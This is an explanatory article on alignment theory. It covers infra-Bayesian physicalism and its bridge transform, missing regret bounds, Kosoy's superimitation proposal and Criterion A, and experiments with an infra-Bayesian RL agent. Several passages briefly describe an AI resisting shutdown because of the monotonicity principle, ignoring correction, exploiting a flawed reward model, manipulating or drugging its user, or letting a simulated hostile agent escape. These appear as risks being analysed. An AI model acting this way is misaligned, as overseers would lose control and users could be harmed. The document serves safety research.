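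Kosoy and Appel define "following π" so that it constrains the agent only on histories that it really lived through, meaning that the universe also ran its program at every earlier step. Otherwise, the agent would have to take responsibility for any copy that somebody ran with false memories, and it could never trust its own memory enough to learn. The definition also ignores cases in which a computer the agent uses for calculations returned false results. Kosoy and Appel call the definition tentative and expect a future regret bound to show whether it is right.

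### What Kosoy and Appel proved

The 2021 theory includes about twenty propositions with proofs, most of them about the bridge transform. One shows that the transform always exists and preserves what the original hypothesis implied about outputs and physics. Another shows why the agent must apply the transform to each hypothesis separately. Suppose the screen shows P's output under one hypothesis and the opposite under another. Each hypothesis alone implies that P runs. But if the agent first mixes them half and half, the screen is equally likely to show 0 or 1 whatever P outputs, so the mixture no longer implies that P runs.

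The proof appendix to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) also shows that the transform is continuous, so a small change in a hypothesis causes only a small change in the result. This holds only if Γ and Φ are finite. For example, suppose a needle points to 0 if P outputs 0 and to 1/n if P outputs 1. However large n is, the needle's position reveals the output, so P definitely runs. In the limit both positions are 0, and P might not run at all. The restriction to finite sets matters because real physics appears to involve continuous quantities.

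The result most relevant to regret is a consistency check against ordinary infra-Bayesian theory. Kosoy translates a model from that theory, with a clean boundary between the agent and its environment, into a physicalist hypothesis, and every policy has the same loss in both versions. The proof assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent actually does, so it would not cover a predictor that simulates what the agent would have done in other circumstances.

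A regret bound for an ordinary agent with a fixed, non-random policy therefore also holds for the translated hypotheses. This gives physicalism a regret bound of sorts, but only for worlds where a Cartesian agent would have done just as well. Even there, the 2025 bound does not apply directly, because its algorithm chooses actions at random.

### The monotonicity principle

The original theory has an odd restriction on what an agent can want. Its bridge transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal other programs running. As Kosoy explained to Filan, there could be structures below the level of quantum fields that encode large numbers of suffering people. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it has to assume that any program it dislikes is running, no matter what the agent does.

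The result is the monotonicity principle, which states that running more programs can never make an outcome worse. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green one. A universe that contains neither experience must be the worst outcome, and one that contains both must be the best.

Suppose the designers want the agent to like the red room and hate the green one. The table shows the losses they might choose and the losses the agent would act on. Kosoy proves that the agent replaces each loss with the highest loss among all outcomes that include at least the same experiences.

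| Experiences the universe provides | Loss the designers chose | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red only | 0 | 0.6 |
| Green only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designers wanted the agent to prefer no experience to the green room alone, but it is indifferent between them. It also won't try to avoid the green room once it has seen the red one.

People can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or an empty universe, so a reader of the 2021 theory asked how it could describe human preferences. Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." One possibility was that people are not perfect physicalists, since nothing in their evolution required them to be. Another was that people who seem to prefer death to some other outcome really expect some chance of an afterlife. Kosoy and Appel also considered accepting the theory's monotonicity principle.

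Accepting it would be awkward for safety, because an agent that cares only about its own experiences would treat death as the worst possible outcome and so have a reason to resist being shut down. Kosoy and Appel thought the effects would be milder for an AI that had learned its user's preferences. Such an AI would choose wrongly between destroying everything and allowing something even worse, but it would face that choice only after something had already gone badly wrong. They also noted a more realistic danger, that an AI serving several users might create a separate world for each of them and ignore atrocities against a copy of Bob in Alice's world.

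### A solution and its cost

Ogren describes Kosoy's solution, the conservative bridge transform. It keeps only the distributions from the original transform in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis allows, along with others needed for consistency. A program therefore runs only if the hypothesis requires it to. If the screen stays blank whatever P outputs, and the hypothesis leaves that output open, the agent now concludes that P is not running. The agent can also accept the designers' losses in the table unchanged, because a universe can definitely provide the red room alone. Kosoy has since called the solution "seemingly satisfactory".

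The new version loses a property that matters for learning. In the original theory, a more informative hypothesis never introduces new possibilities about which programs run. Ogren gives a counterexample for the new version, with one program and one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the program's output concludes that the program is not running, while an agent that knows the output is 1 concludes that it is running, because any fact about a program that a hypothesis includes counts as part of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar fix in 2021 but set it aside because they expected that losing this property would make learning harder in some way.

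Without this property, a safety argument could also fail. Suppose running the program has a loss of 1 and not running it has a loss of 0. The vague hypothesis implies a worst-case loss of 0, and the more exact one implies a loss of 1, although both are true. The argument from a regret bound to a limit on catastrophe assumed that reality could be no worse than the worst case under any true model, which can be false with the conservative transform. A physicalist safety case would need either to restrict the hypotheses or to connect the agent's estimated loss to the real one in some other way.

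Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle still reflects a real limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but can't confidently learn that one isn't. This will restrict the guarantees anyone can prove, which matters for safety cases because they often depend on showing that something is not happening.

### What a regret bound would need

Kosoy told Filan in 2022, "We haven't actually proved any loss bounds in this article", but expected some simple ones to be possible. If an agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, and the experiment adds almost nothing to its loss, its total loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for running a program whose output it needs, if that also adds little to its loss.

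Three years later, Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. He wrote that researchers still had to define a form of regret that physicalist agents could learn to reduce, then prove bounds on it. He considers such bounds essential for proving that an agent is safe. The table compares what physicalism has with the 2025 bound for robust decision making.

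| Part of a regret bound | 2025 bound | Physicalism |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | E2D with a suitable estimator | None |
| Hypothesis class | Imprecise models of observations | Joint beliefs about programs and physics, with no standard class to study |
| Rounds | Separate decisions or episodes | A proposal based on training time |
| Benchmark | The maximin value | A proposal based on the best policy for the agent's own source code |
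| Learnability | Depends mainly on the fuzzy DEC | A proposed definition, with no class shown to meet it |

Rounds are difficult to define because a physicalist loss applies to the whole history of the universe at once. The universe may also run the agent's program on several histories, so there isn't a single sequence of decisions whose losses can be added up. The theory also has no general rule for updating beliefs after each observation. The agent instead chooses a policy in advance that covers everything it might see.

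The benchmark is a problem because the calculation depends on the agent's source code. The bridge transform is used to locate that particular program in the universe, and the loss may also depend on the program. An ideal agent would need to be a program whose behaviour is the best possible for an agent with exactly that source code, and such a program may not exist. Different programs that each use their own source code in the calculation may also produce different recommendations.

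In place of an ideal agent, Kosoy and Appel define a score called physicalist intelligence. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well as the agent. Using base 2, an agent that only one policy in 1,024 can match has a score of 10. They expect that agents with arbitrarily high scores exist, because a program could search through all policies. But the score only ranks an agent against other policies and doesn't measure its loss. An agent with a loss of 0.9 scores about 20 if only one policy in a million can match it, even if some other policy has no loss. A high score therefore can't replace R in the limit on catastrophe.

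Physicalist agents can fall into traps like any other agents, so a class of hypotheses about the physical universe is generally not learnable. A theorem would have to exclude traps, assume the agent gets outside help, or give a weaker guarantee.

### A proposed definition

Kosoy has sketched a definition that takes the last of these options. It covers only what the agent learns about mathematics and takes the agent's beliefs about the physical universe as given. The agent has three parts. A "learner" runs experiments on a "simulator", a computer that can execute any program. After τ steps of training, the learner writes a program for a "controller", which then acts in the world.

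In simplified notation, the agent learns a hypothesis Θ about mathematics if

$$\sum_{\tau<N} \mathrm{Loss}_\tau(\text{agent}) \le \sum_{\tau<N}\left(\min_{\pi} \mathrm{Loss}_\tau(\pi) + q_\tau\,\varepsilon(\Theta,N)\right)$$

Each round is a different length of training, from 0 to N − 1 steps. The benchmark is the best policy the learner could adopt at that point, given how it behaved in shorter training runs. The regret allowed per round is ε, which must approach zero as N grows. The factor q_τ is the highest probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that the universe contains a copy of the agent that has followed its method up to that point. If this probability is one in a thousand, the allowed regret is a thousand times smaller, so an agent cannot meet the condition just by being unlikely to exist.

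The definition allows the learner to choose its experiments at random, because nature could otherwise behave differently in exactly the cases the learner checks. It also ignores the side effects of running programs on the simulator, since an agent that took them into account could not experiment freely. Kosoy recognises that ignoring them could be dangerous, but argues that programs in the simulator are unlikely to learn how to attack other computers, because they receive no outside observations during training.

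A proof that an agent met this condition would still be a weak safety premise, partly because the condition averages regret over lengths of training. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, every q_τ is 1, N is 1,000 and ε is 0.01. The total regret can then be as high as 10, so the agent could fail completely after 10 of the 1,000 training lengths. A developer who trained the agent only once would need to know that the chosen length was not one of those 10.

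The benchmark also depends on the agent's beliefs about physics. Suppose an experiment will cause a disaster, but the agent assigns that outcome a probability of one in a million. The best policy under those beliefs may be to run the experiment, and an agent that does so has no regret under this definition. A safety case would need separate evidence that the agent's physical beliefs were good enough, because the regret bound could not supply it.

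### Progress since 2021

In the year after publishing the theory, Kosoy worked mostly on regret bounds for bandits and reported little progress on the theory's open problems. Work since then has mostly extended the definitions. One note proposes a way to handle infinitely many programs. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the bridge transform to quantum theory. Its hypothesis uses the standard quantum probabilities for each measurable quantity but leaves the correlations between quantities open. The transform then determines which copies of the agent exist and what they have observed. The result resembles the many-worlds interpretation but differs from the traditional version. This suggests that the framework can describe realistic physics, but not that an agent could learn such physics efficiently.

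Kosoy has renamed the theory "formal computational realism". The new name is closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy, and Kosoy points out that the theory could count as a rejection of physicalism, since it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about mathematics. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a regret bound under either name. The May 2026 implementation does not use the bridge transform.

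Computation is likely to be a serious obstacle too. Ten programs with yes-or-no outputs give 1,024 computational universes, and α can be almost any of their about 10³⁰⁸ subsets, far more than any computer could list. A cleverer method might avoid listing them, but the difficulty of computing the bridge transform is an open question.

Not every safety case would need physicalism. Kosoy told Filan that simpler infra-Bayesian models should be enough for a first study of many problems, including agents that build smarter agents. A program that controls traffic lights doesn't need hypotheses about other universes, so its designers can leave them out. The missing regret bound matters more for a system that forms its own theories of the universe and its place in it, because restricting it to a small hypothesis class would take away that ability.

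## Physicalist superimitation and the guarantee it hopes for

All the regret bounds so far assume a fixed reward, loss or measure of harm. For a general-purpose assistant, nobody knows how to write down a formula for what people want. Developers therefore usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the assistant to score well on it. A regret bound for such an assistant would apply to the predicted reward, which may differ from what people want. In physicalist superimitation, Kosoy's proposal for closing this gap, the AI would infer a user's goals and pursue them better than the user could. The proposal is still informal, and its hoped-for guarantee depends on unproved conjectures.

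### When a learned reward is almost right

Suppose an assistant chooses among many answers, whose true values range from 0 to 1. The best answer is worth 0.9. The reward model scores every answer correctly except one, which is worthless but gets a score of 1. If that answer makes up one in 10,000 test examples, the reward model's average error is only 0.0001.

Suppose the assistant's regret in learned reward is at most 1,000 over a million decisions. The benchmark gives the worthless answer every time. Any other answer earns at least 0.1 less learned reward, so the assistant can give other answers at most 10,000 times on average. It therefore gives the worthless answer at least 990,000 times on average, and its regret in true reward is at least 891,000. A tighter bound on regret in learned reward would raise both of these minimums.

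A low average error does give some protection if the data cover every answer well enough. Let ε be the average error, and let d be the share of the data taken up by the rarest answer. An assistant that always picks the highest-scoring answer then has a true regret per decision of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{d}$$

The assistant can go wrong only if the reward model underrates the best answer, overrates the chosen one, or both. If the average error is ε, these two errors add up to at most ε/d. In the example, d is at most 0.0001, so this limit is no lower than 1 and rules nothing out. A real assistant with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-word answers, so d is at most 10⁻⁴⁷, and limiting regret to 0.01 per decision would require an average error of 10⁻⁴⁹ or less.

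*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains why good test results are weak evidence here. Training against the reward model changes the assistant's answers, so it may end up giving ones that were rare or absent in the data. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a less obvious danger, that the assistant can get stuck near a bad answer that scores below the best one but above its current average, which delays training. In experiments across many environments, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* found that optimising an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowers the true reward. It also derives a rule for stopping before that point, with regret bounds.

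Another remedy is to keep the assistant close to a policy that people already trust. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves a lower limit on how much the true reward improves over that starting policy. Scale both rewards so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, and let r be the correlation between them. If the new policy's average learned reward is m, the true improvement is at least

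$$r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

Here χ² measures how much the new policy differs from the old one, and it grows quickly if the new policy often gives answers that the old one rarely gave. Suppose r is 0.9, the learned scores follow a bell curve, and the new policy picks at random from the old policy's highest-scoring answers. If it picks from the top half, the guaranteed improvement is 0.46 standard deviations. For the top tenth it is 0.52, but for the top hundredth it is −1.78, so the new policy could be much worse than the old one. The theorem therefore guarantees improvement only under mild optimisation. Kosoy wants an AI that can optimise without limit, which requires getting the goal right.

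### The proposal

Kosoy first called the proposal PreDCA, for "Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance". She was calling it physicalist superimitation by the 2023 overview, and has since renamed it computational superimitation, or COSI. In a review of her own work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, she called the proposal the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment. But the learning-theoretic agenda doesn't depend on it, and she expects the same theory of agents to help with other approaches, including debate.

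*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* specifies what the AI should do. For each hypothesis about the universe, it would:

1. Identify all the agents among the programs that the universe runs.
2. Work out which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no user or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome according to how much the user wants it.

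The AI would then choose the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, judging the outcomes in each hypothesis by the preferences of the user in that hypothesis. This describes what the AI should optimise, but nobody yet has a practical algorithm for doing so. The table shows the progress on each part.

| Part of the proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| Find out which programs the universe runs | Defined, by the bridge transform |
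| Measure how much a policy resembles an agent's | Defined, but only as a toy model |
| Detect the agents in a hypothesis | Informal |
| Pick out the user | Informal |
| Infer the user's goals | Tentatively defined. That the answer is unique is conjectured, and the first version of the conjecture was false |
| Pursue the goals better than the user could | Informal |
| Show that the AI's beliefs will match the user's | Conjectured, in informal terms |

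### Measuring agency

The universe runs a great many programs, and most of them have no goals. To find those that do, Kosoy proposes the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. It gives a policy π the score

$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U,M}\left(\min_{\pi':\ \mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U,M)\right)$$

U is a utility function that the policy might be pursuing. M stands for the beliefs the policy might hold. M is a universal programming language, and ζ_M is a set of beliefs that gives more weight to worlds with shorter descriptions in that language. K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object.

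The minimum is the length of the shortest policy that achieves U at least as well as π does, according to those beliefs. It is large if π does something that no simple program could do. The last term subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs. ADAM then takes the highest score over all possible goals and beliefs.

Suppose no program shorter than 9,000 bits can play chess as well as a certain chess program. If it takes 500 bits to describe the goal of winning at chess and suitable beliefs, that program scores at least 8,500. A rock scores about zero, because a very short program can also do nothing.

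The last term addresses an objection to inferring goals from behaviour. Any policy is perfect at the goal of doing exactly what that policy does, and Kosoy cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann as using this kind of reasoning to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal a utility function. Under ADAM, describing such a goal takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the subtraction cancels the credit for perfect performance and the goal scores about zero.

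A policy's score is at most about its length in bits. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of those bits that contribute to the policy's agency. AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world and that no computer could run, has an infinite score.

A reader of the overview pointed out a problem with the cap. A short program can be a formidable agent if it searches through a vast number of plans, but if it is 3,000 bits long, it scores no more than about 3,000, however well it achieves its goal. Kosoy agreed and said she regards this version of ADAM as a toy model. A realistic version would have to account for running time as well as length. She also conjectures that adding random bits to a policy does not raise its score on average. If that were false, a policy might score as more agentic just because it is noisy.

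Applying ADAM to a person raises further questions. A policy maps inputs to outputs, but a person's inputs could be the light reaching the retina or the signals reaching the cortex, and it isn't clear whether inner speech counts as an output. An AI that watches someone through sensors might also learn to describe the sensors instead of the person. Nobody can observe what the person would have done in situations that never arose. Kosoy hopes physicalism will help with these problems, because its hypotheses describe which programs the universe runs, and a program determines a response to every input, including those it never receives. She says she doesn't know how this would work for humans in practice.

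### Picking out the user

An agent detector might find animals, other AI systems, people who died long ago and perhaps aliens, and the AI must not serve all of them. For simplicity, Kosoy assumes a single user.

In the original version, the AI looked for its "precursors", the agents that could have prevented it from existing. It sorted them into humans, harmless others and likely simulators, and discarded any hypothesis that contained a simulator. Kosoy had no concrete plan for building the classifier this required. The definition of a precursor also had a gap, because if a hypothesis makes it certain that Alice builds the AI, supposing that she doesn't contradicts the hypothesis.

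The later version uses cause and effect to identify the user as the agent whose loop of mutual influence with the AI closes soonest. Suppose the AI starts up in a room with the user, who can see everything it prints on a screen, while a camera shows the AI much of what the user does. Each affects the other within moments, and no other agent is in such a tight loop with the AI during its early history. One way to measure the loop is to imagine that one agent acts at random and calculate how much the other's observations would reveal about those actions.

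This depends on no other agent in the room scoring above the threshold on ADAM. Kosoy compares the danger to *The Fly*, in which an insect gets into a scientist's teleporter. Today the other agent would more likely be an AI model that the user consults on a phone. If that model counts as an agent, it could be in almost as tight a loop as the person holding the phone.

The AI would infer the user's goals only from the user's life before the AI began to influence them, so it would gain nothing by persuading or drugging the user into wanting something easier. It also could not gain by seizing a keyboard, as it could in the earlier example of an operator who types in scores. But the AI would have to reconstruct the user's past from whatever evidence remains, and the proposal does not bound the error in that reconstruction.

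### Doing better than the user

Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims for a system that performs about as well as the person it learned from, or better only because it makes fewer random errors. A "superimitator" should pursue the same goals much more effectively than that person. But behaviour reveals a goal exactly only if the behaviour is optimal for that goal, in which case the AI can't improve on it. If the user's behaviour is less than optimal, the AI's errors about the goal might cancel out the benefit of its greater skill.

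The AI therefore needs some advantage over the user. Kosoy considers giving it more actions or better sensors, but this alone would not make the AI any better at thinking. The AI might also confuse having the sensory experiences of a happy person with making that person happy. She prefers to give it faster computers, or computers that can run calculations the user cannot. This would build on her work on metacognitive agents, which choose programs to run and learn from the results.

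The agent also has to combine hypotheses that contain different users. Averaging the users' utilities ignores deals that would benefit all of them. Kosoy suggests adding a round of Nash bargaining, which picks the policy with the largest product of the users' gains over a fallback. The fallback would be the policy chosen by averaging.

### Criterion A

The guarantee that Kosoy hopes to prove is that the AI would meet what she calls Criterion A. An AI meets it if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, where the expectation is based on the user's own beliefs:

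$$\pi_{\text{AI}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Theta_{\text{usr}}}\left[U_{\text{usr}} \mid \pi\right]$$

U_usr is the user's utility function and Θ_usr is the user's beliefs. Kosoy calls the half about goals axiological alignment and the half about beliefs epistemic alignment.

Criterion A ties a superhuman AI to the beliefs of a user who knows less. Kosoy defends this by arguing that someone deciding which AI to switch on can judge the options only by their own beliefs, and that by those beliefs an AI that meets the criterion is the best choice. The AI can still end up knowing far more than the user, because it starts from the user's beliefs and then updates on more evidence.

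The second half addresses "inner misalignment", in which a learning process produces a model that is itself an agent with harmful goals. An AI whose starting beliefs are too far from the user's might settle on a hypothesis the user would never have accepted, such as the simulation hypothesis in the previous section. Or, if it were certain that running a program has no side effects, it might simulate a hostile agent and let that agent escape.

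Like the definition of learning proposed in the previous section, Criterion A evaluates the AI using beliefs that may be wrong, in this case the user's. An AI could also meet the criterion while helping a malicious user harm everyone else. A safety case would therefore need separate premises about the user's judgement and intentions.

Criterion A doesn't require the AI to accept correction either. Once the AI was confident about the user's goals, it would defer to the user only as far as those goals required. Kosoy thinks the general idea of openness to correction is too unnatural to formalise easily, though weaker versions might be feasible.

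### Whether behaviour determines goals

A proof of the first half would have to show that the goals the AI infers are the user's real ones. Kosoy began with the easiest case, an ideal agent whose beliefs are known. She conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two utility functions, they must be "locally equivalent". This means that near any possible history of actions and observations,

$$U_2 = \alpha U_1 + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0$$

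so the two functions differ only in scale and starting point. A reader asked whether other changes that keep outcomes in the same order, such as squaring every utility, would also leave the best policy unchanged. They would not, because they affect choices between gambles. If Alice values an outcome at 0.6, she prefers it to a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 1. After squaring, the sure outcome is worth only 0.36, so she should prefer the coin toss.

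The same reader then showed, with another question, that the conjecture was false as stated. If Alice never enters a casino, a second utility function could match hers everywhere except that it assigns 0, the lowest possible value, to every life in which she enters one. Her policy is ideal for both functions, but the second assigns the same value to winning a fortune in the casino as to losing her home there. Kosoy accepted the counterexample and thinks other versions of the conjecture might be true.

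That mistake would only make an AI avoid casinos. A more dangerous mistake would be to overrate an outcome that Alice has almost no chance of bringing about. Her behaviour would look the same whether or not she valued the outcome that highly, but a more capable AI might be able to reach it and would then aim for it. The reward model had the same problem, except that here the data is Alice's life. A theorem that covered only the outcomes within her reach would not be enough for an AI meant to do things she can't. The theorem would also have to cover imperfect agents, since people do not have infinite scores on ADAM. Kosoy suspects that the remaining ambiguity in such cases could be resolved arbitrarily or by being cautious, but has not proved it.

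### Whether the AI and the user would agree

The case for epistemic alignment depends on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, the hypothesis that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar ones and share most of their evidence.

This fails for Cartesian agents, which describe the world in terms of their own inputs. Simulators have more reason to target a powerful AI than its user, so the AI has more reason to believe it is being simulated. The AI and its user could therefore see the same room and reach very different conclusions about what is producing their observations.

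Physicalism might remove the difference. The AI watches the user closely, so any simulation good enough to fool the AI must also simulate the user. If the user is a physicalist too, they count as being wherever the universe runs their program, including inside that simulation. The AI and the user should then give the simulation about the same probability, and the AI will not act on a simulation hypothesis that the user would dismiss.

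One possible gap is that a crude copy of the user might fool the AI even though the user would not recognise it as themselves. Kosoy suggests that the agent detector could also accept crude copies. In an early sketch, she noted that the conjecture might hold only for agents with similar goals. That could make the argument circular, since the AI is supposed to get its goals from the user through the beliefs they share. The conjecture is also hard to state precisely, because physicalist agents have no general rule for updating their beliefs.

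The AI's starting beliefs also matter. If a hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe in the AI's language than in the user's, the AI initially gives it about a millionth of the weight that the user does. Evidence can correct this unless the AI first makes a mistake it can't recover from. Kosoy thinks the problem may not be critical, and that the AI could make more use of the beliefs it infers from the user if necessary.

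Another reader objected that a harmful agent might arise in the procedure that searches for good hypotheses, rather than inside a hypothesis. Kosoy replied that the AI would use an algorithm with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges to the right hypothesis. That requirement is reasonable, but the proposal then cannot replace the missing regret bound for physicalist agents, because it needs that bound, or something very like it, as a premise.

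### Whether people are physicalist agents

Both halves of the argument also depend on what kind of agent a person is. Kosoy considers three possibilities.

If people are physicalist agents, the AI can be one too, and the agreement conjecture could apply to both. The main obstacle used to be the monotonicity principle, which conflicts with ordinary human preferences, but Kosoy now thinks she has a way around it.

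If people are Cartesian agents, the AI could reason from the user's point of view, treating the boundary between the user and the world as the special one. Kosoy calls such an AI a "transcartesian" agent and has only an early sketch of it.

The remaining option is to pair a Cartesian user with a physicalist AI and translate the user's goals into physicalist terms. Under the original theory, the translation would lose any wish that certain programs not run, such as simulations of people suffering. Kosoy suggests this might not matter much, because the AI would have little reason to run such programs. But that is a guess about what the AI would find useful, and a guarantee should not rely on it. As it stands, the agreement conjecture also would not apply to a Cartesian user, so this option would need a different argument for epistemic alignment.

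### The objection that people have no coherent goals

Many critics object that there is no utility function to find. People contradict themselves, change their minds and make choices they regret. Some psychological theories describe a person as several agents with different aims.

Kosoy's main reply is that anyone who asks whether an AI is "safe" or "aligned" is assuming that people have reasonably well-defined values, since the words make no sense otherwise. She compares these values to the Sun's centre of mass, a concept astronomers can use even though no exact fact settles which particles belong to the Sun. She also points out that people often change their behaviour when they learn that it is irrational, which suggests that it was not what they really wanted. As for multiple selves, she prefers to study the simplest model first and extend it if it proves inadequate. Several selves might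 also cooperate so well that they act as one.

This is a good argument for studying the simple model, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate enough for a guarantee. Astronomers can ignore the ambiguity about the Sun's centre because it is tiny compared with the distances they measure. A powerful AI, however, might seek out the outcomes where two equally good descriptions of a person's values disagree most. A proof would need to bound the user's loss in such cases, and the proposal does not yet include a way to measure it.

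## Building an agent that the theorems cover

Nobody has built a superimitator or a physicalist agent, but one infra-Bayesian agent exists as working code for far simpler problems. Manish Aryal and 14 co-authors presented it in May 2026 in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They worked outside Kosoy's group, with support from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

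Their agent always follows the policy with the best worst-case outcome under its current beliefs. It runs neither E2D nor a proven approximation of it, so the 2025 bound doesn't cover it. The code shows how a computer can store and update imprecise beliefs, and the experiments show when the agent's caution helps and what the agent gives up for it.

### Storing and updating imprecise beliefs

An imprecise model usually contains infinitely many probability distributions. For an urn with between 40 and 60 percent red balls, there is one for every percentage in that range. The program needs only the two at the ends, because the expected value of any bet is lowest at one of them. In general, it stores only the corners of the set. Independent intervals for 30 arms would still form a box with about a billion corners, although the agent can drop any corner that never determines the worst case.

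Each stored item is an "affine measure". It consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f is the total reward, the item values a policy at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f] + b$$

and the agent uses the lowest value among its items. Every item in the example below starts with a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, so at first this is the ordinary worst case. Observations then change both numbers. If the agent observes an event L, the update is

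$$\lambda' = \lambda\,\mu(L), \qquad b' = b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[(1-L)\,f\right]$$

The new scale includes the item's probability for the event. The offset gains the reward that the agent would have expected from the branches that didn't happen.

A small example shows why the agent keeps track of those branches. A light turns green or red. If it is green, the agent receives 0.5 and the game ends. If it is red, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.3 and a gamble. The agent considers two models possible and assigns them no probabilities. Under model A, the light is red 80 percent of the time and the gamble's average reward is 0.5. Under model B, the light is red 40 percent of the time and the average reward is 0.2.

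Before the light comes on, the plan "gamble if red" is worth 0.5 under A and 0.38 under B. The plan "take the sure reward if red" is worth 0.34 under A and 0.42 under B. The agent plans to gamble because that plan has the higher worst-case value, 0.38 rather than 0.34.

When the light turns red, the infra-Bayesian update keeps the agent from abandoning its plan. If the agent instead conditioned each model on red separately and took the worse result, it would value the gamble at 0.2 and the sure reward at 0.3. It would then abandon the plan, even though it had already allowed for a red light.

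| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scale after seeing red | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Offset after seeing red | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Scale after renormalising | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Offset after renormalising | 0 | 0.33 |

Renormalising makes a constant reward of 0 worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 worth 1. The agent subtracts 0.1 from both offsets, then divides everything by 0.6. The gamble is now worth 0.67 under A and 0.47 under B, and the sure reward is worth 0.4 under A and 0.53 under B. The gamble's worst case is 0.47 and the sure reward's is 0.4, so the agent gambles, as it had planned.

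If the agent has only one item, renormalising removes the offset and returns the scale to 1, which leaves ordinary Bayesian updating. The agent can also combine the two kinds of uncertainty by averaging some hypotheses using probabilities and keeping others side by side without assigning them probabilities.

### Where caution made a difference

To check the code, Aryal and colleagues first gave a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same single set of probabilities and ran both on four two-armed bandits. With matched random seeds, the two agents behaved identically. The theory predicts this, because with only one set of probabilities, the worst case is just the value under that set.

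The second experiment used a bandit whose reward probabilities could change every round for unknown reasons. The first arm's probability of giving a reward of 1 was always between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's was between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. It would have done so even after a long run of better results from the first arm, because the probabilities might have been set to lure it into switching.

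The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second arm. In its worst case, the first arm has a reward probability of 0.7 and the second 0.4, so the agent loses 0.3 a round compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent certain of those same probabilities pulls the first arm. In its worst case, the probabilities are 0.3 for the first arm and 0.8 for the second, and it loses 0.5 a round. The comparison somewhat favors the infra-Bayesian agent, because the Bayesian agents in this experiment were each certain of one corner of the range. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen the second arm.

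The third experiment was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice somebody has predicted. A transparent box holds 1 dollar. An opaque box holds 10 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box alone or take both. If the predictor is right with probability α, the average rewards are

$$\text{one box: } 10\alpha, \qquad \text{two boxes: } 11 - 10\alpha$$

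Taking one box and taking both boxes each earn 5.50 dollars on average when the predictor's accuracy, α, is 0.55. When it is 0.9, one box earns 9 dollars and two boxes earn 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes when α was below 0.55 and one box when it was above, which is the best policy in each case.

Many reinforcement learning methods assume that the world responds only to actions, and they can fail when it responds to the agent's policy. This agent succeeded because it evaluates whole policies, using a model that includes each policy's effect on the prediction. But the programmers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The worst-case rule probably contributed little, because the agent was already certain how its environment worked.

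### The trap bandit

The last experiment tested learning and caution together. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, but not in a "safe" one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The reported regret implies that this chance was 1 in 100 per pull and that each run lasted 100 rounds.

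The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents had probabilities for both. Regret here is the loss compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
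| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

With a badly wrong prior, the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs, against 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. The pattern of regret suggests that the Bayesian agent usually kept pulling the dangerous arm until it learned from the first catastrophe that the world was risky. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true, hardly helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5 percent.

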